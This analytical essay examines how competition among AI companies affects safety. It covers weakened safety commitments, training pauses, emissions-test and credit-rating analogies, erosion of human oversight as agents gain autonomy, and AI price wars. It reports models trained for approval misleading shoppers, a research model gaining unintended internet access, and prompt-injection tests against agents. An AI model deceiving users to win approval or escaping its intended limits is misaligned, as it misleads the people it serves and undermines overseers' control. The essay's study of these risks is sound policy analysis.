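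El and Zou also didn't vary the number of competitors. A monopolist that trained its model to maximise sales could get the same result, so the experiment tests the effect of rewarding a model for approval. Competition makes the problem worse if it pushes more companies to train their models this way. That seems likely, and the protests over GPT-4o suggested that some users reward companies for doing so, but the experiment doesn't show that competition has this effect.

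The results of Tsoy's model and this experiment probably differ because of what customers can see. The travel agencies in the model suffer when their chatbots make mistakes, so they pay to prevent them. The simulated shoppers had only the two sales pitches to go on, and none returned a product that had been misdescribed. If so, competition should strengthen safeguards whose absence quickly hurts the customer, and weaken those whose absence is hidden or hurts someone else.

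### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023, leading AI companies have published frameworks for handling serious risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these rely heavily on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to add particular safeguards before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. In their 2025 frameworks, for example, OpenAI said it would halt development of a model in its highest risk category until suitable safeguards were in place, and Meta said it would not release a model in its second-highest category.

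Some of these promises had exceptions for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

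One reasonable argument for such exceptions is that if a dangerous model is already available, a company that holds back may lose customers without making anyone much safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the extra danger from a new release its marginal risk, and notes that some companies use this measure to define how much risk they will accept. It also warns that small increases can add up. If every company is willing to release a model that adds up to half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, ten companies could each release one and together add about five points without any of them breaking its own rule.

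An exception also makes every safeguard depend partly on the least careful company, which is how things go wrong in the race model. But a clause that permits weaker safeguards doesn't prove that the company has used it.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published the third version of its policy. In earlier versions, it had promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic later made the same argument in its prospectus.

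The change in the text is documented, but its cause is harder to establish. Anthropic blamed competition and had reason to worry about its rivals, but any company that wants to relax a burdensome promise would find it convenient to blame competitors. Anthropic may also have had technical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, and a promise to stop at a threshold is difficult to keep if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. To show that rivalry caused the change, we would need to know what Anthropic would have done without rivals, and we cannot learn that from the company's documents.

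That February, competition may have helped weaken one of Anthropic's promises, but the company kept its two limits on military use even though the Defense Department had other suppliers. A promise not to train a model limits everything a company can sell, whereas the military limits affected a small part of Anthropic's business, at least until the government tried to punish the company.

### Pauses, and competition on trust

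Competition does not always force companies to hurry, as OpenAI stopped work twice in two months. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In September, after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused work again for eleven days. It then resumed frontier training with no live internet access. Its new controls can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

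These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, because they show that even a company with several close rivals can stop for a week or two when something has gone wrong. But both pauses were short, and they interrupted training rather than the sale of existing models. The September pause also followed a failure of control that could have hurt OpenAI itself, so the company had a selfish reason to fix it. Stopping for a year because of a danger that has not yet appeared is much harder, and these pauses give little evidence of whether OpenAI would do that.

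Companies have also strengthened safeguards without an accident to prompt them. In 2025, several developers applied stricter protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rivals have adopted some of the same practices. Sixteen developers agreed in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and more than two dozen companies had signed the European Union's voluntary code by December 2025. A company loses less business by adopting a practice when its rivals adopt it too.

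Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliability can all change the result. A bank choosing a model to answer its customers has good reason to pay more for one that rarely makes things up. The public sometimes rewards caution too, as the rush to Claude in February showed.

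But some customers, like the Defense Department, want fewer safeguards. Competition on trust also works only for safeguards that outsiders can judge. Anyone could see that Anthropic had turned down a contract, but very few customers can tell whether a company spent two weeks or two months testing for biological risks, because developers keep much of the relevant information private. A company could publish an impressive framework, give its testers less time, and lose hardly any sales.

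Governments can correct some of this by demanding information that customers can't get and by making companies pay for harm to bystanders. Workers have less influence because their employer decides whether to pay for safety.

### What experts make of the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first, and that delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Governments face the same choice between speed and caution when they think other countries are racing ahead. The report finds little evidence about how well leading developers' voluntary measures work in the long run, and it does not say that safeguards have got worse.

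In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI in late 2025, each rating those in their own field. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes companies or countries more likely to release unsafe systems, was among the five risks they judged most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

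The financial threshold is low for a technology to which individual companies commit several hundred billion dollars, so the figure is not a forecast of mass death. It is also an average of opinions, and people who study AI races may be unusually worried about them. Even so, the experts did not expect companies to resist competitive pressure on their own. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit.

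The same experts were just as worried about power becoming concentrated in a few hands, which they gave an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They thought practical, affordable precautions by companies and governments would reduce the risk from competition to 7 per cent and the risk from concentrated power to 11 per cent. This is at most a hint that the harms of competition are easier to reduce than those of concentrated power, because the ranges around the original estimates overlap and the experts may have imagined different precautions.

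## What has competition done to safety and honesty in other industries?

Nearly all AI companies sell in one worldwide market, and there is no similar market with fewer companies to compare it with, so we can't tell from their record whether having more competitors makes them less careful. Economists have found better comparisons in car testing, credit ratings and hospitals, where competition varied from place to place or a government changed the rules.

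### Inspectors who need repeat business

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, but private garages do the testing, and the state fixes the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages make much more from repairs. Drivers whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, so a strict garage loses business.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After allowing for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage, it found that each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7 per cent of cars failed, each extra competitor turned a little over one failure in a hundred into a pass. At that rate, about 39,000 more tests would have been failures over the four years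 if no garage had had a competitor that close.

Two comparisons suggest that the higher pass rates don't simply reflect cleaner cars in busy areas. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, don't compete for drivers, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The other comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's fault codes, but the car's computer then needs many miles of driving to complete its self-checks. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unfinished checks and newer cars with only one, so the newer cars were harder to cheat on. With each extra competitor, the pass rate rose by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and barely changed for the newer ones. Bennett and colleagues still don't call their results definitively causal, because garages choose where to open.

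New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no competitor nearby, they passed about one percentage point fewer cars than established garages. But each nearby competitor raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages.

Later research on carmakers supports the same conclusion. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Chopra and his co-authors combined data on real emissions with measures of competition, such as the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead. They found more cheating where competition was fiercer. However, less competition doesn't guarantee cleaner cars. Three German carmakers agreed with each other to limit the size of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid, which left more boot space but increased pollution.

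Credit rating agencies also depend on the companies they inspect. They grade how likely a company is to repay its bonds, from AAA down to D. The company pays for the rating and wants a high one, while the investors who rely on it pay nothing. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Then the share of ratings issued by a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007, faster in some industries than in others.

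*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used those differences to see how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), roughly one company in five had a rating one step higher than it would otherwise have had. Comparing each company only with itself over time lowers the figure to one in nine. Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P graded as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

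Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency could earn an extra $10 million now by inflating its ratings, with a one in five chance of losing all its future business as a result. If that business is worth $60 million, the expected loss is $12 million, so the agency does better by staying honest. If a new competitor reduces the value to $40 million, the expected loss falls to $8 million and the agency gains by inflating its ratings. But a monopolist might have even less reason to be honest, because its customers couldn't go elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation seems to work best with modest competition. They also cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency began to compete with the first.

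Becker and Milbourn's findings are disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used the same measure of competition, Fitch's market share, and found no relation between it and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn also tried to control for such differences, so the result seems to depend on how researchers do it. Bae, Kang and Wang's result on rating levels doesn't explain why ratings became worse at predicting defaults, but it weakens the case that Fitch was responsible.

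Studies of other kinds of ratings give mixed support to Becker and Milbourn. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* examines structured finance, in which banks turn pools of loans into securities, when the established agencies already had very poor reputations. New agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones, and the established agencies seemed to become more generous as the newcomers' share grew. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings to win business.

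### Hospitals with and without fixed prices

Competition among English hospitals seems to have saved lives under one set of rules and cost lives under another.

In 2006 the National Health Service (NHS) began offering patients a choice of five hospitals for planned treatment. It had also been moving hospitals to fixed prices, so they could no longer compete on price. In theory, competition should then improve care if the price is higher than the cost of treating an extra patient. For example, if the NHS pays £5,000 for an operation that costs the hospital £4,000, spending another £100 per patient on better care would cut the hospital's surplus per patient from £1,000 to £900. The hospital would recover that money if the better care attracted at least about 11 per cent more patients. If the price were £3,900, the hospital would lose money on every extra patient and have no financial reason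 to attract them.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals' results in 2003, before the reform, with those in 2007, after it. They measured competition with an index of concentration that adds up the squares of hospitals' market shares, so two equal hospitals score 0.5 and four score 0.25. Because a good hospital may attract more patients, they predicted the shares from factors such as patients' distance from each hospital instead of using where patients went. After the reform, a 10 per cent lower index went with a 2.46 per cent lower death rate among heart attack patients, or about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2 per cent. Deaths from all causes also fell, though by less, and spending did not rise. They found no effect when they made the same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform.

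*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) examines the same reform by looking for a change in trend. From mid-2006, the heart attack death rate fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas where competition was one standard deviation higher. The two studies agree, which is reassuring, but both examine one reform in one country, so anything else that changed in competitive areas at the same time could have biased both results.

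Heart attack patients usually go to the nearest hospital by ambulance, so hospitals were not competing for them. Researchers use heart attack deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality because the deaths are hard to hide and hospitals have little scope to turn away emergency patients (Mordoh 2011). If the studies are right, competing for planned operations also made hospitals better at treating emergencies. Cooper and colleagues think better management explains this, since other research found that hospitals with more competition had better managers and that better-managed hospitals had fewer heart attack deaths.

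In the 1990s, by contrast, hospitals negotiated prices with local public bodies that bought care for their residents. To estimate the effect of competition, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, counted the hospitals within a 30-minute drive of each other and used changes in government policy, which promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. More competition was associated with more heart attack deaths but shorter waiting times. Buyers could compare prices and waiting times but had very little information about the quality of treatment, and Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals facing competition cut back on the parts of care that buyers could not observe.

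A commentary published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, objects that the studies of the 2006 reform rely on routine hospital records, in which heart attacks are not always easy to identify. Statistical adjustments also may not fully remove differences in how ill each hospital's patients were. The commentary accepts at most a marginal benefit from competition. In the United States, most studies of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, find that competition under fixed prices reduces deaths, but one study of Los Angeles found the opposite. Cooper and colleagues report that this may be because Medicare paid hospitals there too little for heart attack patients.

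### Who chooses, and who gets hurt

The four cases differ in who picks the seller, what attracts that person, and whether anyone else suffers if the quality is poor.

| Market | Who chooses | What wins their business | Who bears the harm | Price | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York garages | Drivers | A pass | Everyone who breathes the air | Fixed | More lenient tests |
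| Bond ratings | Companies selling bonds | A high rating | Investors | Not fixed | More lenient ratings, though researchers disagree |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Local public bodies | Low prices and short waits | Patients | Negotiated | More deaths, shorter waits |
| English hospitals, from 2006 | Patients and their doctors | Good care | Patients | Fixed | Fewer deaths |

New York fixed the price of an emissions test and the NHS fixed the price of an operation, but competition had opposite effects in the two cases. Sellers who can't compete on price compete on whatever else their customers want, which for patients is survival and for drivers of polluting cars is a passing result. Bennett and colleagues suggest that low fixed prices can even encourage cheating, because sellers can't compete honestly by cutting prices.

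Patients can't easily judge a surgeon, but their family doctors send many people to the same hospitals and learn how those patients fare. The NHS also began publishing more information about hospitals around the time it let patients choose between them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fixed prices and how much from better-informed choices.

Research on stock market analysts, which Becker and Milbourn also cite, suggests that competition can improve quality even when prices aren't fixed. Big investors indirectly pay for the analysts' forecasts and soon find out whether the forecasts were right. A bond rating, by contrast, may take ten or twenty years to prove wrong, and the investor it misleads isn't the rating agency's customer.

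### Three kinds of harm from AI

Competition should reduce wrong answers to paying users if they can spot the mistakes, because they choose the model and suffer from its errors. A programmer whose code fails to run finds out within minutes, but someone who asks whether a contract is safe to sign might not find out for years, and in the meantime may prefer whichever model is cheaper or more reassuring. A company's technical staff, who see thousands of answers and learn which models fail, could help its employees choose a model as family doctors help patients choose a hospital. The hospital studies also give some reason to hope that competition reduces faults nobody notices, because the engineering that makes a model reliable at writing code might make it more reliable at reading contracts.

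But AI providers set their own prices, which makes their market more like the hospital market of the 1990s. A provider under pressure to charge less could spend less on checks that users can't see while keeping its answers quick and fluent.

New York's garages are the closest comparison when an AI tool harms someone other than the customer. A landlord who wants to mislead tenants, or a marketer who wants a thousand fake reviews, will prefer the model that refuses least. Like the Defense Department, these customers need only one provider to agree, and new providers with few customers may be the most willing. Workers can also be harmed this way, because their employer is the customer. Competition among providers of staff-monitoring software would push them to satisfy the employer, who may not care whether the software wrongly accuses someone of idling.

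In New York, competition had almost no effect on tests of newer cars, where the rules left less room to cheat, even though drivers wanted a pass just as much. A government might similarly protect strangers from harmful AI, without reducing the number of providers, by setting a technical standard that outsiders can check.

Customers have almost no reason to pay for protection against a risk everyone shares, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Suppose a safeguard would cost each of a provider's million customers $20, or $20 million in total, and would prevent $100 million of expected harm spread evenly across 8 billion people. The benefit is five times the cost, but each customer's share of it is just over one cent. Even a customer who understood the danger perfectly would save money by choosing a provider without the safeguard. Similarly, New York garages won customers by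 passing dirty cars in emissions tests, even though those customers breathed the same air as everyone else.

The credit rating research gives reasons to doubt that a provider would adopt the safeguard anyway to protect its reputation. A good reputation is worth less to a company that expects competitors to take its future business. Becker and Milbourn add that a temporary boom can make cheating more tempting, because current profits are large compared with those a company would lose later.

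### Where the comparison breaks down

AI products change much faster than hospitals. A family doctor can spend years learning which hospital is good, but the OECD found that a leading model typically keeps its place for only a few months. By the time users learn a model's faults, the provider may have replaced it with one that has different faults. Fast replacement also lets providers correct visible mistakes quickly, so it probably strengthens competition on qualities that users notice quickly and weakens it on those that take time to discover.

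Harm from AI may also be more concentrated. Pollution from New York's lenient garages came from tens of thousands of separate decisions, each with little effect. A single AI provider can give the same bad advice to millions of people, or release a model that causes a disaster. The average effect across 11,423 garages is therefore a poor guide to the worst mistake one of a few AI companies might make.

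In all three industries, researchers could also measure the outcomes they cared about, such as whether a borrower defaulted, using data that public bodies had collected for years. There is no agreed measure of an AI model's safety. Until there is, a government that copied the 2006 hospital reform by publishing quality scores for AI models would risk rewarding providers for doing well on the wrong test.

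## Does competition speed the handing of decisions to AI?

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions is a safeguard, and delegation removes it. Competition encourages delegation. An organisation that uses AI but waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't wait, and AI providers compete to sell systems that work for longer with fewer interruptions.

Both are easiest to see in software, because programmers took up AI agents early. An agent is an AI system that can act, for example by running commands or changing files. After an agent writes a change to a program, somebody decides whether to merge the change into the version everyone uses. Traditionally, another programmer reads it first, and the software company decides whether to require this. While it works, the agent may also ask permission for particular actions, such as deleting a file. How often it asks depends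 largely on the provider's default settings.

### Why two firms might both stop checking

Suppose two firms sell payroll software, and reviewing a change costs $40 in staff time. One change in a hundred has a serious fault that a reviewer would catch and that would otherwise cost the firm $5,000. A review therefore saves $50 on average, which is more than it costs, so a firm with no rival would review every change.

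Now suppose that a firm that skips reviews releases features sooner and takes $20 of sales per change from a slower rival. If the rival reviews, skipping costs the firm $30 per change ($50 in faults minus $20 in extra sales), compared with $40 for reviewing. If the rival skips, skipping costs $50, while reviewing costs $60 because the firm also loses sales. Skipping is cheaper either way, so both firms skip. Each then loses $50 per change to faults, though each would have spent only $40 if both had reviewed.

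This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies the idea to people deciding whether to check what an AI tells them. Delegation that suits each person can lower standards for everyone and become a habit that is hard for anyone to break alone. Hila argues that shared norms can prevent this. A rule requiring both payroll firms to review changes would work the same way.

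The number of AI providers makes no difference to the firms' dilemma, since both firms could buy the same agent from a monopolist. Providers matter because they affect how often agents make mistakes. If competition produced an agent that made a serious fault only once in 200 changes, a review costing $40 would save $25 on average, so it would not be worthwhile even for a firm without rivals. It would make sense for the firm to drop the review, but the reviewer would still lose the power to stop a change.

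### Erosion of control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect competition to speed the handing of decisions to AI across the whole economy, and call the result an erosion of control. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think that organisations that resist AI will fall behind. In their account, AI first handles emails and administration, then runs projects, departments and eventually supply chains too large for any person to manage. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need still more AI to keep up. People can give up authority without wanting to, because each step saves time or money and looks sensible by itself.

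They also argue that the process becomes hard to reverse. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and essential services come to depend on AI so heavily that stopping it would be like shutting down the power grid. Armed forces have a further reason to keep using AI, since a force without it would be no match for one that had it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe where the incentives lead but don't estimate how fast. Their comparison with the power grid also partly weakens their argument, because governments still regulate electricity companies even though no modern country could do without electricity. AI is more worrying because it might also take over decisions about its own operation and regulation.

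Some programmers are trying to keep their skills. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use agents, and 51 per cent said they worked without one when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. But dependence is growing. Anthropic says people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

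Having several providers protects a customer from depending on one company, but does little to make delegation to AI reversible. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 74 per cent of programmers used at least three agents, so most could probably drop one without much trouble. They would probably then give its work to another agent rather than do it themselves. Similarly, the Defense Department ended its dependence on Anthropic by moving to other companies' models.

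### Who reads the code?

Human review of agent-written code seems to have become more common on public software projects, whereas we would expect it to decline if rivalry were steadily removing human checks. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 per cent, much the same as for changes written by people.

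The result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 per cent of agents' changes, the only reviewer was the programmer who had requested them. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5 per cent. If the programmer who requests a change counts as its author, agents' work still gets less independent review than people's. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

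AI also does some of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that when agents' changes to popular projects were reviewed, other agents did all the reviewing in about 59 per cent of cases and people did all of it in about 10 per cent. Some people may have read the code without commenting.

Many public projects have no sales to lose, so they are a poor test of commercial rivalry. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that time pressure was one factor in how closely people examined an agent's work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with agents. But managers at a monopoly can be impatient too, and neither study compares firms with many competitors to firms with few.

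### Agents that stop asking

A provider can remove a check for many customers at once by changing a default. In March 2026 Claude Code still asked permission for every command and every change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this "purposefully conservative", but noted that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. It offered auto mode, in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. On 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

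Many users had already stopped approving each step an AI agent took. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The longest one in a thousand stretches of unattended work grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds.

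Users who did see permission requests approved 97 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They paid more attention to Claude's plans, rejecting 39 per cent of them. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

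The old permission requests may not have protected users much. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, and those who had already seen 50 or more requests stopped it about 5 per cent of the time. Auto mode stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

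An automated check can therefore make users safer while leaving them fewer decisions. By default, Anthropic's system now selects which actions need further review, although users can add their own rules or go back to approving each step. Going back might be difficult in practice. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes than others, and a manager used to that output may not accept less. Some of the gap may exist because more productive programmers turned auto mode on first.

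Competition probably contributed to these changes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own automatic reviewer, and Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists similar features for long, unattended work in both products. But Anthropic was also competing on safety. It commissioned a test in which outsiders planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's model with its automatic reviewer. A monopolist would also have had good reason to change the default if its users approved everything without reading it.

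Default settings can differ as much within a company as between companies. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, users had to approve every action covered by a permission setting and could not turn this off. The researchers found no way to set browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser. The other three agents asked for permission by default at least some of the time. Customers who want an agent that asks before acting may therefore need to compare products as well as providers.

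### The pace of organisational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. AI might find new drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and don't want to preserve existing procedures for their own sake. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the use of AI in high-stakes fields lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

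Anthropic's figures from early 2026 partly support them. The longest unattended runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust and habits mattered as well as the models' abilities. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than people gave them.

However, high stakes don't always make people cautious. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 programmers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action covered, they approved actions without close review more often than other programmers did. Hasty approval while writing code need not lead to hasty use of the software, since a hospital might still test the finished product for years before relying on it.

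Change could be as slow as Kapoor and colleagues expect and still go in the direction Hendrycks and colleagues describe. How long the delay lasts depends partly on competition among the organisations that use AI. An established bank might take ten years to change how it approves loans, while a new lender could let AI approve them from its first day. If borrowers prefer the new lender's faster answers, the market can change before most banks do. This is less likely where a new lender needs a licence and the regulator requires a person to approve loans.

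### When competition keeps a person involved

A payroll fault also hurts the firm's clients, whose staff may not get paid. Suppose the law makes the firm compensate those clients, adding $2,000 to the cost of each fault. A review would then save $70 on average, and reviewing would cost the firm less than not reviewing, whatever its rival did. Competition can have the same effect without a law. If each fault led clients worth $2,000 to switch to a rival, the firm would keep its reviewers. As with other safeguards, this protects only clients, and only from faults they can trace to the firm.

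Insurance could strengthen this brake. An insurer that covers payroll faults has a reason to charge less to firms that review their changes, and if it judged the risk well, it could win careful firms from its competitors. Unlike the New York garages, it would lose money by being too lenient. But it would need records of what went wrong, and only 20 per cent of the programmers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

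Customers also ask for control directly. Wu and colleagues asked programmers what would persuade them to give agents more independence, and more than half of the responses were requests for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of what they are doing or a way to undo what they have done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have moved beyond simple approve-or-reject requests towards more structured forms of human oversight. Anthropic initially left auto mode off by default for its enterprise customers, to give their administrators time to review the change.

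Better controls may lead people to delegate more. In an experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants acted as competing firms and could let an algorithm set their prices. They delegated more when they could override its decisions. Customers might therefore delegate more to a provider whose AI is easy to override than to one whose AI isn't, and how much control they keep will depend on how often they actually override it.

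### Would a monopolist delegate more slowly?

A payroll firm with no competitors would not lose $20 of sales by waiting for a review, so it would have less reason to hurry. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds something similar for jobs. In its model, excess automation grows with the number of firms using AI. But a monopolist's clients can't leave when something goes wrong, so the firm may be able to ignore some of their complaints. If a fault then cost it only $3,000, a review would save $30 on average, and the firm would drop the review even without a rival.

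Government offices often have no competitors. People can't switch to another tax office, so the office can keep a slow human check without losing them, though it might still drop the check if its budget were cut. Citizens would then have to rely on complaints, courts and elections. Armies do have rivals, but how much they delegate to AI depends more on what other countries do than on how many companies sell them AI.

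A monopoly provider could have its agents keep asking users for permission without losing those users to a less cautious product. It might also improve its agents more slowly, which would give customers more reason to keep checking them. But it would still earn more by selling agents that do longer and more ambitious tasks, and customers who wanted closer control could not switch to another provider.

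Reducing the number of providers would probably slow delegation somewhat, but the payroll firms would still compete with each other. Requiring both firms to review their changes would remove the $20 advantage of skipping review, however many companies supplied their agents.

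## Does cheaper AI from price competition speed the replacement of workers?

A payroll firm that stops reviewing its AI agents' work may still employ programmers to direct the agents. If AI gets cheap enough, the firm can do without the programmers too, and competition among AI providers should make that happen sooner. But AI prices would fall somewhat even with a single provider, because the technology keeps improving, and many workers keep their jobs for reasons other than the price of AI.

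### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

In June 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens read by its GPT-5.6 Sol model and $30 per million written. By the end of September it charged $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, found comparable to a much more expensive OpenAI model. The price of using coding agents fell even further. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, which accounts for 96 to 99 per cent of its token costs according to Woolf, and OpenAI cut the charge for this rereading from 50 cents per million tokens to 10.

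Token prices can mislead, because a newer model may use many more tokens on the same job. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead measured what it cost to run models through whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on hard science questions and nearly twelvefold on competition mathematics. Answers that cost $100 would cost $19 in science and $9 in mathematics a year later. Their software engineering test is the closest to a real job, but they had only 13 data points for it and couldn't be sure that prices had fallen at all.

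Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because leading models became larger and reasoned for longer. Employers now pay far less for last year's level of performance but more for the best, so falling prices mainly threaten jobs that existing models can already do.

### How much of the fall comes from rivalry?

Any company can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the computing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If prices in general fall faster than open-weight prices, they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins.

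On the science questions, chips account for a factor of about 1.4 a year, algorithms for 3.2 and margins for only 1.15. On mathematics, margins account for a factor of about 2.5. The error ranges are so wide that competition might have contributed nothing. It might also have contributed more, since companies may look for better algorithms to undercut one another.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives competition a larger role. Du finds that prices began falling faster around May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents per million tokens. But OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month, offering roughly GPT-4's performance for a sixth of the price, and dating a change with a statistical test doesn't establish its cause. The price of DeepSeek's later R1 model is better evidence that margins had been high. R1 cost 55 cents per million tokens when OpenAI's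 comparable o1 cost $15. DeepSeek may have been more efficient or willing to lose money, but a gap that large is hard to explain by costs alone.

Du also finds that the cheapest models' prices halved about every 13 months, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. This contrast is partly due to how Du classifies models. A model counts as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million tokens, so one whose price fell below that would leave the category.

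The price cuts of 2026 look more like a price war. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent. Without that cut, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have been better value. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models on 22 September. Woolf sees tit-for-tat in this, but doubts that anyone cuts a price by 80 per cent for that reason alone. Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less computing than its predecessor.

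Competition also has less room to lower prices as they approach costs. After DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75 per cent in May, an industry insider told Global Times that the company was charging little more than the cost of the electricity (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026).

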